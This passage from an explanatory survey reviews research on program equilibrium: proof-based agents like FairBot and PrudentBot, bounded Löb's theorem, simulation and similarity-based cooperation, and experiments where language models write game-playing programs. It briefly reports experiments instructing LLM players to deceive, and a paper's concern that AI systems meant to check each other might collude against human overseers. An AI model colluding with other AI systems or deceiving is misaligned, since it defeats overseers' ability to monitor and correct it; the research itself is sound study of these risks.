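The short paper appeared later in 2014 at a workshop of AAAI, a large annual artificial intelligence conference. LaVictoire and colleagues revised their argument to fit the workshop's topic, how agents can interact without prior coordination. They begin by observing that real agents usually have some information about each other, and treat access to source code as the extreme case. They keep FairBot and PrudentBot but leave out the general theory of modal agents. They also suggest that the results may extend to agents with only probabilistic beliefs about each other's algorithms, as long as deduction remains an important part of those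 agents' reasoning.

Acceptance at the workshop shows that its organisers thought the paper would interest AI researchers, but it is little evidence of what game theorists thought. Workshops also usually review papers less strictly than journals do. The general theory of modal agents seems never to have appeared in a journal, and *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) still cites the long paper as a preprint.

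Some readers disliked the use of oracles and other infinite methods, according to MIRI's *New paper on bounded Löb and robust cooperation of bounded agents* (2016). They worried that some of the results would fail for real computations. Critch posted his answer in February 2016 and revised it several times that year. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published it online in April 2019. The same journal had published Henkin's question in 1952 and Löb's solution in 1955.

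The journal publication of *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (Critch, 2019) is good evidence that specialists found its theorem correct and worth knowing, but weaker evidence about its game theory. Only four of the 11 works it cites concern program games, and two of those are the 2014 papers. The article also doesn't cover PrudentBot or modal agents in general.

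The paper's abstract claims that the programs can outperform "classical Nash equilibria", meaning equilibria of the base game, whose only equilibrium is mutual defection. Two FairBots still form a Nash equilibrium of the program game, so the result does not challenge the concept of Nash equilibrium.

### How well did the logic hold up?

Both 2014 papers stated that versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length were "well-known among logicians", and that all their theorems would hold for programs with suitable limits. This was too confident. The logician Pavel Pudlák had studied the lengths of proofs about consistency, but Critch explains in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* that these results did not quite apply, because the programs often refer to the lengths of proofs about themselves. Without that complication, Critch thinks he could probably have cited Pudlák and given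 a fairly quick proof. Even after his article, a bounded version of PrudentBot remained an open problem, and Critch, Dennis and Russell listed it as one in 2022.

Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, raised a different objection to Critch's preprint. He accepted that the theorem might be true but doubted that it applied to FairBot. PA's axioms hold for the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but they also hold in non-standard models, structures that contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary one. Critch's theorem guarantees cooperation when the search limit is above some threshold. Stevens argued that if this threshold were one of the extra numbers, no limit that a real computer could use would be high enough.

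This objection seems to fail. Anything PA proves is true in every structure that satisfies its axioms, and the ordinary numbers are one such structure. So if PA proves that a threshold exists, some ordinary number is a threshold. FairBot's safety already depends on the same assumption, that PA proves only true statements about ordinary numbers and programs. In practice, the threshold could still be far too large for any computer to handle.

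*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* has since verified part of the theory in Lean 4, a language in which software checks every step of a proof. It specifies a proof system for programs with limited searches and verifies the outcomes of their matches. Some outcomes depend on an open question about proof lengths, and for those it verifies only that the outcome follows if the question has a particular answer.

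It is harder to tell how much notice logicians have taken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of provability logic, revised in 2024, mentions neither the 2014 papers nor Critch, and a web search found no surveys that mention them. The omission doesn't show that logicians rejected the work, because the survey is mainly about what provability logic can express and prove, and the 2014 papers apply that logic without adding much to it. For example, their theorem that any two modal agents have exactly one outcome relies on a fixed-point theorem that Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975. Critch's theorem is new, but it concerns the lengths of proofs, which the survey barely covers.

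### Why did few game theorists take it up?

In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld says that program games seem odd to most game theorists because people can't read each other's source code. He thinks the subject gets too little attention, partly because such games currently have little practical importance.

Filan finds this surprising, since computer programs already trade shares and bid for advertising space, and many researchers study markets run by algorithms. Oesterheld replies that few of these programs can read each other's code. One trader's gain is usually another's loss, so traders keep their programs secret. In an auction, the seller may publish the algorithm that picks the winner, but the bidders don't publish theirs. Game theorists have long been able to analyse this one-sided openness using Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds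 to it.

Governments may be a better example. They have public laws and constitutions, and some announce fixed rules such as never negotiating with terrorists. Critch, Dennis and Russell use such institutions to motivate their work. Oesterheld notes that the example hasn't drawn many people to program games. He suspects computer scientists find it natural to think of a constitution as an algorithm, and that other people may not like the comparison.

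Economists had already published on very similar games, so the odd setting can't be the whole explanation. *Games and Economic Behavior* published Tennenholtz's article and the commitment folk theorem of Kalai and colleagues, and *Econometrica*, one of the leading economics journals, published Peters and Szentes's work on contracts. The MaRDI portal, a database of mathematical research, lists 20 works that cite Tennenholtz, several with titles about auctions, competing mechanisms or codes of conduct.

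Cooperating without an agreed text matters much more to people who expect real, separately written programs to interact than to economists who study contracts or abstract devices. Those economists can assume that each side recognises the other's contract or device.

The MaRDI list includes Critch's article but doesn't show how often economists cite it or the 2014 papers. Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium*, published in the decision theory journal *Theory and Decision*, cites Critch's article, but its programs cooperate without Löb's theorem. His later note on compatibility uses the theorem directly. Todorov and colleagues cite the 2014 papers and Critch only as earlier work on players who can inspect each other's decision procedures. In their own model, players choose numbers that affect how likely everyone is to cooperate, and nobody searches for a proof.

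Much of the work that uses Löb's theorem comes from people concerned with AI safety. Filan recalls a few years in Berkeley when somebody would explain the theorem to him every couple of weeks. It is less familiar elsewhere, and Oesterheld calls it relatively obscure, partly because it doesn't prove much more than Gödel's theorem about consistency. He also finds it hard to give an intuition for why it is true. A game theorist would therefore have to learn some unfamiliar logic to use the proof-based programs, whereas the ε-grounded FairBot requires little more than knowing tit for tat.

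### What does "robust" mean?

When Oesterheld and his co-authors presented their paper on simulation-based programs at AAAI, a game theorist at their poster said it was strange that nobody had formalised robustness as a solution concept. Oesterheld accepts the point and says that "robust program equilibrium", the title of his earlier paper, doesn't name a solution concept the way "Nash equilibrium" does. The complaint therefore applies to both approaches.

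It also has some force, because two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium just as two FairBots do. Stricter solution concepts don't obviously favour FairBot either. One of the best known, trembling-hand equilibrium, requires strategies to remain best replies when opponents have some small chance of making mistakes.

Suppose an opponent means to submit CliqueBot but has a 10% chance of adding a stray space. An exact CliqueBot gets a payoff of 3 nine times out of ten and 1 otherwise, for an average of 2.8. No other program can average more than 1.2. The risk of stray spaces therefore lowers the players' average payoffs but gives neither a reason to switch programs.

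CliqueBot has an advantage over both kinds of FairBot by some standards. The only best reply to CliqueBot is an exact copy of it, so a player who switches to another program always gets a lower payoff. Against either kind of FairBot, a player can switch to CooperateBot and still get a payoff of 3.

Modal agents and simulation-based programs both treat opponents alike if they behave alike, and this property is the nearest thing to a definition. But it describes a single program, not an equilibrium, and DefectBot has it too. It also doesn't explain why the two CliqueBots in Oesterheld's example, which state the same rule in different words, fail to cooperate. Filan points out that these programs do behave differently, because each cooperates only with its own exact text.

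Filan compares this to a gap in decision theory. Somebody could make any decision theory look bad by punching everyone who follows it and giving everyone else $1 million. Most people would call that an unfair test, but there is no agreed definition of a fair one. Oesterheld says most researchers would want the reward to depend on what a person does and not on which theory they follow, but he doesn't think this condition is enough.

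A definition would also have to specify how much defection a program should tolerate. Suppose an opponent ignores the other program's code and cooperates 95% of the time. PA can't prove that the opponent will cooperate, so the proof-based FairBot always defects, and the opponent's average payoff is only 0.05. An ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.01 also cooperates about 95% of the time, and the opponent's average payoff is about 2.9. Critch, Dennis and Russell's probabilistic FairBot could be just as lenient if its required probability of cooperation were 95% or lower.

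All three programs ignore harmless changes in wording, but they respond very differently to a small change in behaviour. Oesterheld thinks the right response probably depends on the game, and gives this as a reason papers on program equilibrium have mostly treated robustness informally.

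## Which approach did later work build on?

Later work built on both approaches. AI safety researchers continued with proof-based programs, while Oesterheld, Vincent Conitzer and their co-authors extended the simulation-based approach in several directions. Other work, including the first experiments in which language models wrote the programs, kept the idea of players who can inspect each other but used neither technique.

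### From proofs to predictions

MIRI, whose workshop produced the modal agents, soon shifted its own research from proofs to probabilistic predictions. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, an online post from about 2017, describes this shift as happening within roughly a year. The new tools were reflective oracles, which NicerBot uses, and logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve those probabilities over time.

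Löb's theorem also prevents a program that relies on proofs from establishing in general that its own proofs are trustworthy. The new framework partly removes this obstacle because the theorem doesn't apply to it. But without the theorem, two predictors lose the mutual cooperation that it gives two FairBots, which the post calls a "Lobian handshake".

The post gives three objections to NicerBot as a replacement: it is not a best response to itself, there is no obvious way to build something like PrudentBot from it, and it doesn't look like the product of a general decision theory. The first objection depends on how NicerBot is defined. In the post, NicerBot cooperates with a probability ε higher than its opponent's, so an opponent can cooperate with probability 1 − ε, still be sure of NicerBot's cooperation, and average 3 + ε. The version that cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise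 matches its opponent doesn't have this flaw, because any drop in the opponent's cooperation lowers its own.

The post's alternative gives each player a prediction written as a string of Cs and Ds. The first letter predicts the opponent's move, the second is the opponent's prediction of the player's move, the third is what the opponent expects the player to predict, and so on.

These predictions come from an endless sequence of moves in which the two players alternate. A randomly chosen player moves first, without a prediction. On each later turn, the player moving sees a prediction that lists all the moves so far, latest first. The probability of a prediction is how often it comes up in the long run.

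ProbabilisticFairBot cooperates if it has no prediction and otherwise copies the first letter. Two copies always cooperate. Against DefectBot, it may cooperate once at the start, but one move doesn't affect the long-run frequency, so it counts as defecting with certainty. The ε-grounded FairBot always has a small chance of cooperating.

ProbabilisticPrudentBot defects if the prediction begins CDC, which means that the opponent cooperates even though it expects defection, as CooperateBot does. A few extra rules for short predictions let it detect such opponents. If ProbabilisticPrudentBot moves first against CooperateBot, it defects, cooperates once and then defects forever. Two copies playing each other defect at first and then always cooperate. The program therefore achieves what PrudentBot does without using DefectBot as a test case or needing a stronger proof system.

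A commenter found two difficulties. One is that no algorithm can work out the outcome of every match, even if each strategy looks at a limited number of letters. A strategy could cooperate exactly when some chosen program halts in fewer steps than there are letters in the prediction. The outcome would then reveal whether that program ever halts.

The more serious difficulty is that real programs have no oracle to supply predictions, so they would have to produce their own. They would also have to rule out an opponent that acts like ProbabilisticFairBot on finite strings and defects on infinite ones. The commenter thought ruling out such an opponent would take a proof about it. Two players proving such things about each other would depend on Löb's theorem again, and might as well use it to cooperate directly.

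Outside MIRI's new framework, work on proof continued with Critch's bounded theorem and, in 2023, his use of Payor's lemma.

### Institutions as programs

In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell apply the proof-based results to organisations that can inspect each other's rules. They imagine two institutions that examine each other's policies, culture and staff, then sign a "cooperative affidavit" with the inspection records attached. It argues as follows:

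1. This document is a self-fulfilling prediction that both institutions will cooperate.
2. Members of both institutions can read it and the records, so they can tell that the other institution will cooperate.
3. Each institution's policies and culture make it cooperate once it concludes that the other will.
4. Both institutions therefore cooperate.

The argument is circular, but the bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that some circular arguments are valid. The affidavit, which is not a contract and adds no penalties, works only if both institutions have already adopted rules like FairBot's.

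Institutions that resemble CUPOD cooperate because they know too little about each other to predict defection. If they open their records, each may conclude that the other will defect, and both then defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell suggest that institutions adopt FairBot-like policies before they become transparent.

They connect this to research on self-fulfilling prophecies, such as currency crises and the effect of teachers' expectations on pupils. These examples show that beliefs can cause their own fulfilment, but not that Löb's theorem explains how. They quote the economist Paul Krugman, who warns that it is very hard to tell a crisis that need not have happened from one that reasonable worries made inevitable.

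The theorem also requires players to be able to represent numbers and computable functions, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and refer to those derivations and the resources they use. The three researchers expect highly general reasoners to have these abilities. An organisation's staff have them in some form, but the theorem doesn't cover people who reason loosely or make mistakes.

Their argument about Nash equilibrium depends less on logic. To settle on an equilibrium in a one-shot game, players need some way of knowing what the others will do, which usually takes discussion or a mediator. The researchers ask why players who can understand each other that well don't reveal binding commitments and do better. This is a good question for software and for institutions with published rules, but people can also be predictable from their past behaviour without having a rule that others could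 inspect.

### Paying to simulate the other player

Vojtěch Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer studied a simpler use of simulation in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023). Only one player can simulate, so there is no regress, and that player must pay a fee to do so. The simulation reveals the move the other player will make, even if that player chooses at random.

In the earlier game, player 1 keeps $3 or sends it to player 2, who gets $6 and returns either $4 or nothing. Without simulation, player 2 would return nothing, so player 1 keeps the $3. Suppose instead that player 1 can simulate player 2 for 30 cents. If player 1 always did so, player 2 would always return the $4, and player 1 could save the fee by sending the money without simulating. In equilibrium, player 1 simulates two-thirds of the time and otherwise sends the money without simulating, while player 2 keeps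 everything 10% of the time. Player 1 averages $3.60 and player 2 averages $2, so both do better than they would without simulation.

Simulation can also make both players worse off. Suppose player 2 can stay out of a game, leaving both players with 0, or join, which gives both 2. If player 2 joins, they also play a coin-matching game in which the winner takes 3 from the loser. Without simulation, player 2 joins and both average 2. If player 1 can give up 0.3 to simulate player 2, player 2 loses the coin game whenever player 1 does so, and therefore joins only 10% of the time. Player 1 then averages 0.2 and player 2 averages 0. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* also shows that deciding whether simulation creates an equilibrium that improves on the existing ones is computationally hard in general.

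The same three researchers extended simulation to all players in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024). Before acting, the players watch a simulation of themselves in the same situation. The simulated players first watch a simulation of themselves, and so on. Each simulation has a small chance of failing, which ends the series. The real players see the results of all the nested simulations.

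This is equivalent to an infinitely repeated game, so the folk theorems for repeated games apply. The failures serve the same purpose as ε in the ε-grounded FairBot. All players see the same history because they watch the same simulations. Cooper and colleagues' programs achieve this with a shared sequence of random numbers. The players need a simulator they all trust, but they don't need to read any code.

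### Similarity, secrets and renegotiation

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Conitzer and three co-authors replace source code with a single number that measures how different the two programs are. Each player observes this number, possibly with some error, and chooses a move in response. A typical program cooperates if the number is below a threshold and otherwise defects.

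Suppose each player chooses only a threshold, and the observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate and get 3. If player 1 lowers its threshold to 0.8 to defect more often, the difference each player observes rises by 0.2. Player 1 then cooperates 60% of the time and player 2 80%, so player 1 averages 2.8. Other thresholds also lower player 1's payoff, so it is an equilibrium for both players to choose a threshold of 1.

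With suitable measures of difference, players can reach the same cooperative outcomes as with full access to source code. This approach is more tolerant than CliqueBot, since a stray space need not prevent cooperation. But cooperation would break down if the measure let a player submit a defecting program that counted as similar to a cooperative one.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) applies similarity to language models, and according to its title, signals of similarity can induce them to cooperate. In its theory, a player considering a change of strategy gives weight b, between 0 and 1, to the case in which the opponent makes the same change, and weight 1 − b to the case in which the opponent doesn't. With the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, a player who switches to cooperation loses 1 and gains 3b, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium if b is above 1/3, and mutual defection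 is the only one if b is below 1/3. At b = 1, this is Rapoport's argument that identical players must choose alike.

Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton addressed private information in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023). Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 10, and each would lose 2 by fighting, whoever wins. Country A would win a war with 90% probability, but country B thinks A is weak and offers only 5. A expects 7 from war, so it fights, and B gets −1 on average. If B knew A's strength, it would concede 8 and keep 2, which is better for both. A could prove its strength by showing B its military plans, but B could use those plans to win.

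DiGiovanni and Clifton let players commit to disclosing information only if the other side has made a suitable commitment. A could then reveal its plans only if B is bound to settle and not exploit them. They prove a folk theorem that gives conditions under which the players reach efficient outcomes without a mediator. They also build on Oesterheld's simulation-based construction to show how programs can implement conditional disclosure and form approximate equilibria.

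The two of them and Nicolas Macé turned to bargaining in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). A safe Pareto improvement changes how the players act so that everyone is sure to do at least as well as before. In the earlier example of two friends who prefer different venues, if each writes a program that always picks its author's favourite, the friends end up apart and get 0 each. Each could add a renegotiation clause, so that if the programs' original choices clash and the other program also allows renegotiation, they switch to an outcome that both accept.

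The clause doesn't weaken a program's original demand, because it applies only when both programs renegotiate. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove that, under mild assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player prefers to use renegotiation. Each is also willing to accept some outcomes that give them no more than their lowest payoff across all efficient outcomes. This guarantees each player at least that payoff. The friends are each guaranteed at least 1, without having to agree beforehand on how to resolve a clash.

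### Language models write the programs

Until recently, almost all work in this field was theoretical. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) mentions one of the few earlier experiments, in which Hutter (2020) found that reinforcement learning agents that were transparent to each other did not reach cooperative equilibria. The 2025 paper tests whether language models can read and write programs for open-source games.

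For the reading test, they collected 239 programs that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model had to predict from the code whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 87.6% of the time. Its accuracy was 84.2% when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so the model wasn't relying on familiar names. Other models improved greatly when told to reason step by step, including Mistral Small, which rose from 40.2% to 79.7%. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

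This is easier than FairBot's task because an opponent that always cooperates doesn't react to anything, so the two programs don't each depend on what the other does.

For the writing test, the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs for both players. One game was ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the other, the Coin Game, the programs moved around a grid collecting coins. A player gained 1 point for a coin of its own colour and lost 2 when the opponent took one. The model rewrote each program ten times, each time after seeing the opponent's previous code and the results so far. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner repeated each experiment ten times. They told some players to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped.

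The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards. The players still adapted, but mainly by rewriting their programs between rounds. GPT-4o judged that only 9.9% of the later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs simplified over time into variants of tit for tat. Such programs can cooperate in a repeated game without reading any code, so their success is weak evidence about program equilibrium.

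Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to model how a population of the three kinds of player would evolve. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both the cooperative and the deceptive players could form stable populations. In the Coin Game, those told only to maximise their payoff took over. They call the results approximate program equilibria. But program equilibrium requires that no player could gain by submitting any other program, and the model compares only three sets of instructions.

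They cite the proof-based papers but use no formal verification, and they leave open whether programs written by language models could meet machine-checked standards of proof. They describe one case of simulation, a Coin Game program that considered each of its possible moves and predicted the opponent's reply with a simple greedy rule.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, independently had the same basic idea. They point out that one neural network can't sensibly take another's millions of parameters as input, whereas a language model can read a short program. In their method, o4-mini reads the opponent's code, writes a program in response, and revises it using error messages and the results of test games. The two players take turns doing this, and the method returns the pair of programs that earned the highest total payoff.

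In three small coordination games, the players quickly reached the best outcome. The hardest, the Climbing Game, gives each player 11 if both choose the first action, but -30 if one chooses the first and the other the second. The programs reached the maximum total of 22. Results were less stable in a grid game where two players must collect food together. Some attempts came close to the best known score of about 0.554, but the average varied a lot and fell towards the end.

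Both players want the same outcome in all of these games, so neither gains by cheating. Two players who both get 11 in the Climbing Game are already in an ordinary Nash equilibrium and don't need to read each other's code to stay there. The language model reads the opponent's code while writing a program, but the finished program doesn't receive it. Lin and colleagues explain FairBot and Löb's theorem at length but use neither in their method. They reject formal verification partly because they consider it sensitive to trivial changes in wording. That is a fair criticism of CliqueBot, but FairBot was designed to avoid this problem.

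### A return to proof

Proof is central to *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Language models wrote proofs about programs rather than writing the programs' strategies. They produced most of the paper's roughly 159,000 lines of Lean code in about two months. Lean checks every step, so nobody has to trust the models' reasoning.

The paper determines the outcome of FairBotₖ against CUPOD, at least for its own proof system. Critch, Dennis and Russell had noticed that the two programs look like mirror images, but the proof checker might treat cooperation and defection differently. In the new proof system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns FairBotₖ into CUPOD, so the two must make opposite moves. FairBotₖ never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CUPOD cooperates,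 as the three researchers had conjectured.

The paper also corrects one of their examples, in which DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. CooperateBot never defects, so a proof that DIMCID's cooperation implies CooperateBot's defection amounts to a proof that DIMCID won't cooperate. Such a proof would make DIMCID defect, so by the bounded version of Löb's theorem DIMCID finds one and defects.

Critch, Dennis and Russell asked when a population that includes FairBots would reward cooperation that is easy to verify. The new paper gives some evidence from simulated populations of eight programs, in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. When the programs could read each other fully, every simulated population reached full cooperation. Sometimes only FairBot survived, but it usually shared the population with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot.

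In a further experiment, programs received only probabilities about which program they were facing. A program cooperated if the total probability of facing an opponent it would normally cooperate with was high enough. When the required probability was 80% and the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, every equilibrium was mutual defection. When it removed 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. The threshold may be this sharp largely because of which eight programs were chosen. It also depends on what the paper assumes about a few matches whose outcomes are unproved. Under the opposite assumption, cooperation still appears when the information removes a large share of the uncertainty, but not at a single threshold.

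A more general theorem explains why partial information can fail. If both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other sees, equilibria in which neither player randomizes can only produce the equilibrium outcomes of the base game. For example, a player who can only test the opponent's program on certain inputs can't deter the opponent from defecting on others.

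The paper treats cooperation as a possible danger, because AI systems meant to check each other might collude against their human overseers. In that case, its results would be a reason to limit what such systems can learn about each other. The paper acknowledges a large gap between these small programs and language models.

The table lists these works by the technique they use.

| Work | Year | Technique |
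|---|---|---|
| *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* | About 2017 | Neither: predictions from an oracle |
| *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* | 2022 | Proof |
| *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* | 2022 | Neither: a measure of similarity |
| *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* | 2023 | Simulation by one player |
| DiGiovanni and Clifton on disclosure | 2023 | Commitments, with simulation in the program version |
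| Critch's use of Payor's lemma | 2023 | Proof |
| *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* | 2024 | Simulation watched by all players |
| DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé on renegotiation | 2024 | Neither: renegotiation clauses |
| Cooper and colleagues | 2024 | Simulation |
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | 2025 | Neither: language models read and write code |
| Lin and colleagues | 2025 | Neither: language models read and write code |
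| *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* | 2026 | Neither: signals of similarity |
| *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* | 2026 | Mainly proof, with some simulating programs |
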